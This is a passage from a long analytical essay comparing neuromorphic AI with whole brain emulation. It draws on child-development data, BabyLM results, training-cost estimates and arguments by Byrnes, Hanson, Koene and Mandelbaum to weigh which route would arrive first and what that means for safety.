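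The neuroscience did not keep up. Spaun appeared in 2012 and could do eight tasks, and the Human Brain Project started a year later because so much was still unknown. Nobody has since built a human-level learner from the brain's principles. Bostrom had acknowledged that he might be underestimating the difficulties. He had also said the job would be unexpectedly hard if the brain depended on a huge amount of inborn wiring, with a separate complicated design for each ability. The evidence since then supports his view of the cortex more than his hope that a few learning rules would be enough for the whole brain.

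He was more clearly wrong about backpropagation. In 1998 he wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose steeply with size. It also needed someone to supply the correct answer for every output, which he thought would rarely be possible outside specialised tasks. Zador credits faster computers, especially graphics processors, and much larger data sets with overcoming the scaling problem. Modern networks are otherwise very similar to those of thirty years earlier. Language models largely avoid the need for someone to supply answers because they learn to predict the next word in ordinary text, which already contains the correct word.

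It is still unsettled whether the brain uses anything like backpropagation. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* notes that networks trained with it can develop responses like those of neurons in the visual cortex or of the grid cells that help animals navigate, which suggests that brains may use a comparable method. If backpropagation can substitute for the brain's own learning rules, the designers of a neuromorphic AI need to discover less about plasticity than Bostrom assumed. They would still need to find out which drives and inborn structures lead children to learn what they do.

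## How much learning an infant-like system needs

A designer who knew which drives and inborn structures children start with could build a system that starts as an infant does, but it would still have nearly everything to learn. Premise 4 is that it can learn this with a practical amount of resources. The phrase "infant-level learning" can make the job sound easier than it is, because it can mean either that a system starts with what an infant has or that it needs to learn only what an infant learns.

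A system that needs only what an infant learns has little to learn. By their first birthday, most children can crawl, grasp things, recognise their family and understand a few words. A machine that had learned this much would be remarkable engineering, but it could not do any job that a copy of an adult could do. The argument for the generic route depends on a system that starts like a newborn and goes on to reach adult ability. In the United States, a person finishes school at about 18 and becomes a surgeon after about 13 more years of university, medical school and hospital training.

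### What a childhood contains

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, assume that young children are awake for about ten hours a day. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, cite an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. If children over five are awake for about 14 hours a day and go on hearing words at the same rate, their experience adds up as follows:

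| Age | Waking hours so far | Words heard so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,700 | 2 to 7 million |
| 2 | 7,300 | 4 to 14 million |
| 5 | 18,000 | 10 to 35 million |
| 12 | 54,000 | 24 to 84 million |
| 18 | 85,000 | 36 to 126 million |

Other estimates are higher. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the total at about 50 million words by age five, or an average of 10 million a year. The table also leaves out reading. A teenager who reads for an hour a day at 200 words a minute takes in another 4.4 million words a year.

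Even the highest of these figures is tiny by the standards of language models. Llama 2, a 2023 model, learned from 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is at least 16,000 times as many words as an 18-year-old has heard.

Children also get help from adults, but the amount varies. Warstadt and colleagues note that the share of speech addressed to the child can differ by a factor of ten or more between cultures and social groups. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, who speak very little to their children directly. Tsimane children still learn to talk, so a machine might not need a dedicated tutor to learn a language. But the same review cites evidence that children learning English gain much more from speech addressed to them than from speech they overhear.

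A child's own actions are harder to count. Children turn their heads, walk around things, pick them up and drop them, and so choose much of what they see. A camera on a child's head records the resulting view, but not the decision to look or what the child expected to find.

### Words and pixels

Whether a child or a language model has had more data depends on whether we count bytes or words. Suppose a camera at a child's eyes saved ten small colour images a second, each 224 pixels square. By the age of five, the uncompressed images would fill about 99 terabytes. At four bytes per token, Llama 2's training text fills about 8 terabytes. The child would have received about 12 times as many bytes as there are in Llama 2's training text, but that text contains at least 57,000 times as many words as the child has received.

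Neither comparison measures how much there was to learn. Most of the 99 terabytes is repetition, since each image is nearly the same as the one before. Text is much denser because writers pick out what seems worth saying. The sentence "the stove is hot" tells the reader something a picture of a stove wouldn't show. But watching a cup fall for a few seconds shows how it speeds up, tips and breaks in more detail than anyone would write down. The few words a child hears are also connected to things the child can see and touch, so each word may teach more than it would on a page.

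The fairest test is to give a machine what a child gets and see what it learns.

### Learning words from one child's camera

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a system on recordings from a camera that one boy wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video, about 1 percent of his waking hours, provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. One neural network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. They trained the networks, without supplying the meaning of any word, to make the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment and less alike when they did not.

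The researchers then gave the system a word and four frames from the boy's recordings and had it pick the matching frame. It was right 61.6 percent of the time for 22 common concepts such as "ball", "car" and "crib", where guessing would score 25 percent. CLIP, a similar system trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 percent. A version trained on shuffled pairs of frames and utterances scored 26.7 percent, so the original system had learned from hearing words while their objects were in view.

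The model did much worse on images from outside the home. On photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background, it scored 34.7 percent, while CLIP scored 99.4 percent. Two-year-olds understand about 300 words on average and have no trouble with picture books. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to make meaningful generalisations. The experiment supports this for common nouns in familiar rooms.

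One child's recordings might have been unusually easy to learn from. In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child's Egocentric*, Vong and Lake (2026) therefore used software to transcribe about 500 hours of video from three children, which gave them seven times as many utterances. Systems trained separately on each child's recordings all learned to match words to objects, and what they learned partly carried over to the other children's homes. Changing the design of the language network made only a modest difference.

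Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, got a far less encouraging result when they trained two common kinds of image-and-language model on 863 hours of video from cameras on young children's heads. The models scored 53.6 and 50.5 percent on a test of nouns, adjectives and simple grammar, where guessing scores 50. The same designs scored 66.5 and 61.9 percent when trained on a similar number of captioned web images.

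Part of the reason is that the tests differed. Vong and colleagues mostly tested frequent words with frames from the boy's own surroundings, whereas Lin and colleagues included rare words, whole sentences and unfamiliar styles of picture. The rest seems to be that people at home often talk about things that are not in view. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well words match the images that accompany them, the captioned images scored 0.92 and the children's video 0.01. The better of the two designs could cope with a lot of mismatch, still scoring 61.2 percent after the researchers gave three quarters of the captioned images the wrong caption. But it could not cope with the mismatch in ordinary family life, which children manage to learn to talk from.

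Lin and colleagues suggest that models lack several things children use. Children follow a speaker's gaze and pointing, connect speech with events that happen shortly before or after it, and learn what words mean by acting on things. If they are right, a generic system must have these abilities from the start or learn them early, and more video alone may not help much.

### Learning to see from three months of video

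Infant-like systems have done better at seeing than at naming things. Aw and colleagues trained a model on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, equal to about three months of one child's waking life. The model is given one whole video frame and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. It can copy what things look like from the first frame, but it has to use the few visible patches of the second to work out how the objects and the camera have moved.

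After training, the researchers could get answers from the model without giving it any labelled examples. To outline an object, they shifted one small patch of it and had the model predict the rest of the picture. Whatever moved with the patch belonged to the same object. Similar methods gave the distance of objects and their motion from one frame to the next.

The model judged which of two points was farther away with over 90 percent accuracy. It was nearly perfect on most short tests of physics, such as what happens when a hand pushes one object into another. It found outlines as well as several systems trained on large numbers of human-labelled images, though not as well as the best one. The results were similar when the model learned from just 132 hours of one child's video, or when it saw that video only once, in roughly the order the child had lived it.

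These results are better evidence about innate structure than the word-learning results, because the researchers varied the structure. A version that hid equal shares of both frames did substantially worse on the same video. So a small choice about what the model predicts, which evolution could easily have built in, made a large difference to how much it learned. Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism", the view that an infant may be born with an architecture, a learning rule and some fixed procedures for using what it learns, while the knowledge comes from experience.

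The fixed procedures also add to the designer's work, since the researchers wrote the patch-shifting tricks by hand. The model learns only a small part of what an infant understands. It processes two frames at a time, so it cannot learn that a hidden toy still exists, and it has not learned the name of anything.

### Grammar from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The smaller amount is roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years, and the larger is a generous estimate for a whole childhood. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

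| Learner | Words or tokens of text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, a winner in 2023 | 10 million | 80% |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million | 85% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| GPT-2, an older design | 100 million | 75% |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 84% |
| Individual adults | | About 90% |

The best small models trained on 100 million words slightly beat Llama 2 on this test. Going from 10 million to 100 million words added only five points, so most of this learning happens in the first 10 million.

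Bazin and colleagues give several reasons not to conclude that machines can now learn grammar as children do. The models train on about as many words as a child hears, but the text is often unlike what children hear. Only about 10 percent of GPT-BERT's training text came from conversations with children, and the rest included encyclopedia articles and educational web pages. The models also read the same text repeatedly. Since 2025 the rules have allowed ten passes, so a model in the larger category can read a billion words in total, whereas a child hears each sentence once and can at most replay it from memory. The best models are also trained partly to fill gaps using the words on both sides, whereas a listener hears words in order.

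Models trained on about as many words as a child hears also fail at some of the grammar that linguists care about most. To turn "the boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front, although "is" comes first in the sentence. Children learn to pick the verb of the main clause rather than the first verb. Bazin and colleagues report that these models score hardly above chance on question formation, and that increasing the training data from 10 million to 50 million words does not help.

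Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky think children can learn grammar from the words they hear because they are born with constraints specific to language. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the small models neither prove nor refute this view. The models may lack an inborn grammar, a general learning rule that nobody has tried, or the wants that lead children to ask questions. Whatever the reason, a designer cannot yet expect a standard network to learn grammar as well as a child does from the same number of words.

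Adding pictures has not helped so far. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), no entry that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. In 2025, the organisers added a category in which a larger language model acts as a teacher. In the winning entry, the small model completed stories, and the teacher marked them for coherence, readability and creativity. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that this entry averaged 37.6 across all tasks, compared with 43.5 for the best baseline that simply read 100 million words. They still consider interaction worth pursuing.

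A better network design or training task has helped most in all three rounds. Many teams presented easy sentences before hard ones, roughly as parents do, but this brought no consistent benefit. These results favor the generic route in one respect, because designers can change the initial architecture and learning rules more easily than they can improve the system's early experience.

### Bodies, teachers and timing

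Every model described so far learned from recordings, so none could ask what an object was or pick it up to find out. A system that learns like a child would need a body, either robotic or simulated.

A simulated body is easier to provide, as long as the world around it is good enough. *Incorporating simulated spatial context information improves the effectiveness of contrastive learning models* takes a step toward this by placing an imaginary observer in a simulated house. The observer saw the same objects from slightly different positions and in changing light, which improved what a vision model learned. A reader's comment under *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* proposes a more ambitious version for mice, in which researchers would fill a real laboratory with cameras and sensors, build an accurate simulation of it from the data, and train a network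 to run a simulated mouse there.

A simulated childhood would need convincing people as well as rooms and furniture, and the people would be harder to simulate. They would have to answer questions, take offence, play games and change the subject, as the people around a real child do. Language models could play some of these roles, but a system raised by them might pick up their mistakes. Human teachers could take part only if the learner ran at about human speed.

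Timing may matter as well, because the brain has sensitive periods when it is unusually open to one kind of experience, and it may not be able to make up later for what it missed. If one of a kitten's eyes stays closed for a few weeks early in life, the animal may never see properly with it, although the same treatment has little effect on an adult cat. People who start a new language as adults rarely lose their accent. A machine built on the brain's learning rules could have the same problem, and a gap in its early experience might show up only years later.

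The order of training data seems to make fairly little difference to existing networks. The vision model of Aw and colleagues did about as well on shuffled video as on video in order of age. A designer might therefore be able to leave out sensitive periods, unless they are necessary for stable learning. If a brain-like system permanently stayed as changeable as an infant's brain, new experience might keep overwriting what it had learned.

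### The cost of a failed childhood

At normal speed, an upbringing to the age of 18 takes 18 years. At 100 times normal speed, it takes

$$\frac{18\times365}{100}\approx 66\ \text{days}$$

and the surgeon's 31 years take 113 days. A machine that did not need sleep could do better still, since the 85,000 waking hours of a childhood fit into less than ten years of continuous running.

As Turing expected, the first design would probably fail, so the real cost depends on how many attempts it takes. A designer might discover only when the system should be learning algebra, or making friends, that something was wrong with its initial architecture. Suppose that each design has a chance $p$ of working, independently of the others, and that the simulation runs $s$ times faster than life. If the designers try one design after another, and each upbringing runs its full length, they should expect to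 wait

$$T=\frac{18}{p\,s}\ \text{years}$$

for the first success. If one design in fifty works, that is 900 years at normal speed and 9 years at 100 times normal speed.

Designers could save much of this time by giving up early. If they could recognise nine out of ten bad designs by the age of three, a failure would last 4.5 years on average instead of 18:

| | Normal speed | 100 times normal speed |
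|---|---|---|
| One upbringing | 18 years | 66 days |
| Fifty in a row, all to age 18 | 900 years | 9 years |
| Fifty in a row, most failures stopped at age 3 | 240 years | 2.4 years |

It is doubtful that early tests would work, because some abilities appear late. Charpentier and colleagues tracked how well small language models put made-up verbs into the past tense. Scores did not change for the first 10 to 50 million words of training, then began to rise. A child who hears 5 million words a year would take two to ten years to hear that many. A designer who tested only this ability when the system was one year old could not tell a good design from a bad one.

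Saved copies would also help. If a system turned out badly at twelve because of something that happened at eleven, its designers could return to a copy saved at ten. A fault in the initial architecture would still mean starting again from birth. Designers can also reuse recorded experience, as several groups already do with the same head-camera videos. But a recording cannot respond to what a new learner does, so each new design would have to go through the interactive part of childhood again.

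Trying fifty designs at once would take only 66 days, but it would need fifty times the hardware, and researchers couldn't use one design's failures to improve the others. Bostrom estimates that one human-level mind needs $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second, so fifty running at 100 times normal speed would need between $5\times10^{17}$ and $5\times10^{20}$. The largest supercomputers passed $10^{18}$ in 2022, so the lower figure would take about half of such a machine and the upper figure about 500.

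Speed is therefore decisive for premise 4. With a robot body and human teachers, each attempt would take a generation, which hardly anyone would call practical. At 100 times normal speed, even fifty failures would be tolerable, but the learner's whole environment would have to run at that speed too. A one-minute explanation from a human teacher would seem to the learner to last 100 minutes. Developers would therefore have to simulate the parents, teachers and friends as well, and nobody has yet built a simulated society good enough to bring up a child.

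Simulation speed also limits learning. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, an 18-year childhood would take 2,160 years. A neuromorphic AI can be much faster if its designers leave out biological detail, but they would have to know which details aren't needed for learning.

### Copying the one that worked

An infant-like machine has to be raised successfully only once, because later machines can copy its connection strengths, while human parents have to start again with every child. If that upbringing and all the failed attempts before it cost $10 billion, and the result were copied into a million machines, each machine's share would be $10,000.

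A developer could raise one system to the age of 18, copy it, and send one copy through medical school and another through law school. Bostrom also suggested that developers might combine the best parts of several trained systems, if the systems were modular enough and built to a common standard. This would be hard with brain-like networks trained separately, because each would represent what it knew in its own way.

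Copying a trained system spreads its mistakes as well as its skills, so if the original had developed a prejudice or bad habit that nobody noticed, every copy would have it. Copying is simplest on ordinary digital computers. The components of analogue neuromorphic chips vary slightly from chip to chip, so connection strengths that worked on one might need adjusting on another.

This strengthens premise 4 considerably, but it does not by itself favour the generic route over emulation, because an emulation is also software. Once researchers had emulated one surgeon, they could run as many copies of her as their computers allowed. But if somebody wanted another profession, the developer of a generic system would only need to retrain a copy of the 18-year-old, whereas the emulators would have to retrain their surgeon or scan someone else's brain.

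### An emulation that arrives educated

An individual emulation needs no childhood, because the person being copied has already had a body, parents, teachers and sensitive periods, in the right order. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes describes an upload as a set of learning algorithms that start from "trained models" taken from a scan of one person. The trained models contain that person's experiences, beliefs and desires.

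Researchers emulating a brain would also find out much sooner whether an attempt had failed. They could test a copied surgeon in a simulated operating theatre and know within a few days whether it could still operate. If it could not, they could change a parameter and run the same scan again the same day. Subtler faults might take longer to notice, but the researchers would not have to wait for the emulation to grow up.

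Emulators have this advantage only if the scan contains what they need. A developer whose child machine fails has lost 66 days or 18 years but can start another. If emulators discover that their microscopes missed a molecule the surgeon's memories depended on, they cannot measure it later, because scanning has destroyed the brain.

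## Whether one route depends on the other, and which comes first

Researchers copying a brain would be less likely to miss a vital molecule if they knew, before slicing the brain, which of its features mattered. They might find this out by studying neurons and synapses one type at a time, or they might have to understand what the brain's circuits do.

Premise 5, that general understanding of the brain is easier to get than a copy of one person's brain, depends on whether copying requires that understanding. If it does, the premise is almost certainly right, because a copy would need everything a generic system needs, plus a scan. If it doesn't, someone might emulate a person before anyone understood the brain's principles.

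### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. They argue that people building an emulation mainly need to know how. If they have a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, the simulation should reproduce the brain's larger-scale activity. For example, neurons in different places sometimes fire in a shared rhythm, which may help bind the parts of a concept together. If the rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct simulation of those will produce it, even if nobody knows what it is for.

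This works only if modellers can ignore what happens below some level of detail. Physicists can predict a laser's light without following each atom, but they can't ignore the smallest movements in a turbulent fluid, because those affect the largest. Nobody knows for certain which of these the brain resembles. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision, so small disturbances sometimes have large effects, but modellers might still be able to ignore most of the chemistry inside that neuron.

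The level of detail that emulators choose to model also determines how much they have to understand. Physicists know basic molecular mechanics well, so a molecular model would require little insight, but it would take an infeasible amount of measurement and computing. A model made of whole brain regions would need far less data, but its designers would have to know what each region computes. Emulators can therefore make up for limited understanding by measuring in more detail, as far as their microscopes and computers allow.

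The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the 2007 workshop, argues in *The Age of Em* that the necessary measurements are manageable. The brain evolved to process signals reliably, so he expects the physical variables that carry signals to be fairly isolated from the rest of the cell. He points out that this isolation has already allowed engineers to build useful artificial ears and eyes. He also argues that because the brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, anyone who could emulate every kind of cell could emulate the whole brain.

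Hanson expects scientists to understand brain cells well enough within a thousand years at most. That range is too wide to show which route will come first. The artificial ear is also a doubtful example of copying without understanding, because its designers knew that an ear turns sound into nerve signals and could test whether their device did the same.

Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation needs some understanding of function. Researchers need theories to recognise which data matter, and some knowledge of the brain's larger-scale behaviour to test their models. The disagreement is over how much understanding emulation needs.

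### Byrnes's examples

Steven Byrnes thinks people trying to copy a brain need a great deal of theory about how it works. Without it, he says, they would write a program that is an enormous list, recording, for example, the properties of neuron 782,384,364 and which other neurons it connects to. He would prefer a program that looks more like ordinary machine-learning software, with named quantities such as a prediction error. In that program, only the parameters holding one person's experience would be unreadable.

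His examples in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* are mostly cases where studying the parts would mislead a modeller. One is the oxytocin neurons that make a mother's milk flow. Researchers found no synapses or electrical junctions that would explain why these cells fire together, and spikes did not seem to govern the release of oxytocin within the brain. A model containing only wiring and spikes would have left out the cause. These researchers knew what their model was supposed to do, but people emulating an unfamiliar circuit would not, so they might not notice that their model had failed.

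Taste aversion, which seems to depend on chemical changes that last for hours, causes a different problem. A laboratory might stimulate the neurons involved and record their activity over the next few seconds. Two cells of the same type might respond differently because one animal had tasted something new five hours earlier, and the recordings would not show why. An emulation could do without taste aversion, but Byrnes suspects that similar changes affect ordinary thought. He finds it easier to recall and use an idea he was thinking about three hours ago than one he last thought about yesterday. An emulated scientist without this effect might be worse at science.

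Receptors can also do more than a scan reveals. Many are channels that let ions into the cell as soon as a transmitter binds, and these are easy to model. Metabotropic receptors start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. Depending on the cell, these reactions might change its learning rule, the genes it expresses or the amount of neuropeptide it makes, on almost any timescale. A microscope might show exactly where these receptors are without showing what they do. Researchers would have to work out the reactions by experiment for every type of neuron that has these receptors.

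Byrnes uses another oddity to question whether neurons are simpler to catalogue than circuits. Some synapses in the thalamus join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its output through a dendrite. If the brain has as many kinds of strange component as kinds of circuit, avoiding the study of circuits saves no work. The numbers are compatible with this, since the mouse brain has over 5,000 types of neuron and Byrnes expects at most a few thousand functional parts. But a robot could measure 5,000 types of neuron by repeating the same tests, whereas working out what a circuit is for usually takes a new idea.

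Several of Byrnes's examples also come from the hypothalamus, which probably holds little of what makes a surgeon good at surgery. Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to use different levels of detail in different parts of the brain, so researchers might copy the cortex closely and replace the oxytocin cells with a simple timer. That would avoid decades of work, but as Byrnes argues, it would be possible only if somebody already knew what those cells do.

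Existing models support both sides. The fly feeding model made many correct predictions from little more than a wiring diagram and one tuned number, but worm models based on wiring have predicted neural activity badly. Byrnes also quotes a book's account of a dispute over how motion-detecting cells are connected. The dispute had lasted more than half a century, and a 2017 map of the fly's motion circuit did not settle it, even though the map showed which synapses excite and which inhibit. A later network predicted the responses of neurons in the fly's visual system after its designers supplied the circuit's purpose by training the network to detect motion.

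### Neurons and transistors

Byrnes compares a neuron to a transistor. An accurate physical model of a transistor needs dozens of obscure parameters, but in a computer chip a transistor acts as a switch, and a programmer who treats it as one can reproduce the chip's calculations perfectly. The switch model is completely wrong about how temperature affects a transistor. That error doesn't matter, but nobody could discover this by studying a transistor on its own, without knowing what the chip does.

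In the same way, only a tiny part of a neuron's biology may contribute to thought. Researchers could look for that part by combining what they know about algorithms, animal behaviour, brain damage and evolution, and they might then need few measurements beyond the connectome.

Byrnes and Hanson both expect the important part of a neuron's behaviour to be much simpler than the cell. Hanson thinks biologists can identify it by studying cells, while Byrnes thinks they must also know what the cells are for. The comparison with transistors may make both views seem more plausible than they are, because engineers design a transistor to do one job and prevent other effects from interfering. Nothing required evolution to separate a neuron's job from its other processes in this way, and the slow chemistry in Byrnes's own examples suggests that it often didn't.

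### Koene's change of emphasis

Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000 and founded Carboncopies, has moved somewhat closer to Byrnes's view. In a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, he agreed that emulation does not require understanding the brain completely. But he complained that the 2008 roadmap dealt almost entirely with scanning structure and neglected system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does by comparing its input and output signals.

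Koene's example of system identification is Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, which models how patterns of incoming spikes become patterns of outgoing spikes. The method requires recordings from living tissue, and researchers must first decide which signals matter. With a computer chip, for example, they would measure voltages and ignore heat. Koene also asked what "understanding" means, since biologists increasingly treat having a good model of something as understanding it.

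Later, on the podcast *Brain Inspired*, Koene called it "a bit naïve" to expect a working brain from enough scanning and a knowledge of the basic mechanisms. Researchers might collect the wrong data, convert it wrongly or use the wrong model, and to find out they need to know how a healthy human hippocampus behaves, though not how any one person's does. He thinks they need to know enough about human brains to build and test a general model, and can then use a scan to make it into a particular person. Something close to a species-generic emulation would then come before an individual one.

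### Mandelbaum's objections

Mandelbaum's doubts about emulation start with the brain's chemistry. In *Everything and More*, he points out that a connectome omits serotonin, dopamine and other neuromodulators, which can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit. Drugs that alter this chemistry can make someone calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing any connections. If the functions that matter to the mind operate below the level of the neuron, emulators would have to learn and measure more the further down they go, and they would lose the shortcut that made emulation attractive.

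This is a good argument against copying the wiring alone. It is weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, because the more detailed levels that their workshop thought would probably be needed include neuromodulation and transmitter concentrations. A model at one of those levels could include the effects of serotonin, if somebody had measured them.

Mandelbaum also raises the biological theory of consciousness, which holds that experience depends on the particular machinery of living brains. He claims only that nobody has ruled it out. If it is true, an upload would feel nothing. He adds that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload might have no desires, and perhaps no beliefs. In that case, it could still calculate, but nobody would know how to direct it.

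The conclusion about desires is doubtful. If an emulation reproduces the causes and effects inside a brain, the circuits that make a person get up and go to work should drive the emulation too, whether or not it feels anything. The biological theory also gives no reason to expect feelings in a neuromorphic AI that runs on an ordinary computer. The theory matters a lot to someone who hopes to survive as an upload, but it doesn't help decide which route is easier.

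### Understanding the algorithm, then measuring one brain

Byrnes divides the work into two research programmes. In one, neuroscientists work out the brain's algorithm. Like most computer programs, the algorithm has stored quantities that change only under certain conditions. In a brain these include synapse strengths and perhaps, in a few places, the activity of particular genes. The programme is complete when researchers know what the quantities are, where the brain keeps them and what changes them. They could then build a generic brain-like AI, but not a copy of a particular person's brain.

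In the other programme, researchers take one adult's brain and measure the value of each stored quantity. Running the algorithm with those values gives an upload of that person. If the person were a surgeon, researchers in the first programme would explain how practice changes the circuits that control the hands, and those in the second would measure how her own years of practice had changed them.

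Knowing the algorithm would make the measurements much easier. If the activity of one gene in one kind of cell turned out to matter, microscopists could look for that gene's RNA in those cells and ignore it elsewhere. Without that knowledge, they would have to record everything they could and hope it was enough.

Byrnes would start by mapping a human connectome, with as much additional data as possible. Researchers would then reverse-engineer the brain, go back for any measurements they had missed, and only then make uploads. People who hope to skip the reverse engineering would begin with the same map. Byrnes thinks mapping is the slow and expensive part, so both sides can agree to work on it next.

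If he is right, the knowledge needed for a generic system has to come before the first upload. But if researchers already had a complete brain scan by the time they understood the algorithm, an upload might be ready before a generic adult mind, because the generic system would still have to learn what an adult knows. The upload's lead would be up to 18 years if the generic system learned at human speed, but only about 66 days if it learned 100 times faster and the first design worked. Byrnes guesses that a period with uploads but no other brain-like AI would last a couple of years at most.

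The algorithm may be hard to find. The large brain projects of the past two decades did not find it, and it could take another century. Byrnes's argument still supports premise 5, because the premise is only that copying a brain takes longer than understanding the algorithm.

### Spillover from emulation to neuromorphic AI

Bostrom predicts the same order for a different reason. In The Conversation, he writes that emulation would need very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough", which puts him closer to Hanson than to Byrnes. Yet he thinks efforts to emulate a brain would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before they produced even a crude, distorted copy of a person. His prediction could therefore be right even if Byrnes is wrong about the need for understanding.

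The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes how the spillover might happen. For years before anyone emulates a whole brain, there will be partial emulations. These need not speak or think, and might be as modest as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. Researchers will understand some parts of the brain long before others, because some are harder to reach, work more slowly, or vary more from place to place. A whole brain emulation needs every part, but an AI developer can take whichever parts are useful and fill the gaps with ordinary engineering.

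There is little sign so far that brain mapping helps AI development. Neuroscientists have had a complete map of a fly's brain since 2024, and the leading AI systems don't obviously draw on it. Developers might learn more from a human cortex, but the kind of progress also matters. Discovering how synapses in the cortex learn could help them a lot, while a faster microscope would barely help them at all. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes supports mapping brains but expects that anyone pursuing emulation would learn enough about the brain's learning algorithms to make brain-like AI possible. Somebody would then presumably build that AI before an emulation was ready.

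### Why the order worries people

Some people want emulation to come first because a copy of a trustworthy person should have that person's values, whereas nobody knows what a new kind of mind would want. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation offered a safer way to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

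Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI one of the less desirable routes because its builders could succeed without fully understanding what they had made. He would prefer them to work from mathematical principles, which he compares to solving an exam problem instead of copying a classmate's answer. If emulation research leads to neuromorphic AI, funding it could bring about the outcome its supporters hoped to avoid. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* concludes that such research does harm until it succeeds completely, which it probably won't. The essay makes some exceptions, such as for connectomics that does not try to explain the brain's learning algorithms. Emulation might also be worth pursuing if another group had already discovered those algorithms, since the research would then reveal little that was new.

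Byrnes also worries about uploads made with full understanding, because people could modify them. Someone might give an upload a cortex with ten times as many neurons, or replace its human drives with a single wish to raise a company's share price. He would feel safer with an unreadable copy that broke whenever anyone altered it, but he doesn't believe researchers can make one. He would also like neuroscientists to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem, where many human drives originate, well before they understand how the cortex learns.

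Experts have not settled the matter. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* describes a workshop where Koene suggested that emulation might help humans keep pace with AI, but that research towards it might also reveal how to build a dangerous AI. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* lists a similar concern from earlier discussions, which ended without a consensus. The concern depends on brain research speeding up AI noticeably, which was easier to believe in 2014 than it is now, because AI has advanced so far without such research.

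### Training a network to imitate a brain

Some researchers hope to avoid both the detailed biology and the theory. A reply under *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* describes what a workshop group called "lo-fi uploading". Researchers would collect a large amount of data on a brain's inputs and outputs, then train an artificial network to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. This resembles distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs and picks up some of its structure. The writer suggests that AI systems trained on captioned images have already distilled a little of human vision, because people wrote the captions.

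The group would begin with a mouse. Once they had a network that behaved like a mouse, they would train a second network to predict the first one's connection strengths from brain scans. They could then combine scans with recordings of behaviour, using whatever data they had for each animal.

*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, a proposal on the writer Gwern's website, starts from the poor state of brain data. One mouse may have supplied recordings of single neurons, a second an EEG (a recording of the brain's overall electrical activity), and a third a few slices of connectome. No animal has supplied everything. Gwern would combine the data as follows:

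1. Train a network on many brains and many kinds of measurement, telling it which individual and which brain region each item came from.
2. Treat each region as a module, and adjust the modules until together they also reproduce whole-brain measurements such as the EEG.
3. Add whatever general information is available about the person to be copied.
4. Scan the parts of that person's brain that would teach the model most, and continue until the money runs out.

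The better the general model, the less scanning each new person should need. Image generators offer some support for this, since a model trained on a huge variety of pictures can learn a new subject from a few examples. Researchers could also replace individual modules with more realistic simulations as these became available.

The method should work best for what people have in common. A good general model could predict that a surgeon knows what a hospital smells like, but not the name of her first patient, because thousands of names would fit equally well. Gwern suggests that what distinguishes one person from another may amount to a few million letters of DNA and "a few megabytes of personal history". Even if that is right, someone has to find those megabytes among more than 100 trillion synapses. A single memory can involve cells in several regions, so the smallest useful scan might cover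 much of the brain.

### Digital twins and the memories they miss

Stanford researchers have started on the less ambitious parts of this idea. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes a model of the mouse visual cortex that predicts how its neurons respond to images. Experimenters could practise on it, as pilots do on a flight simulator. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes larger models, with about a billion parameters, trained on simultaneous recordings of what an animal sees, how its neurons respond and what it does.

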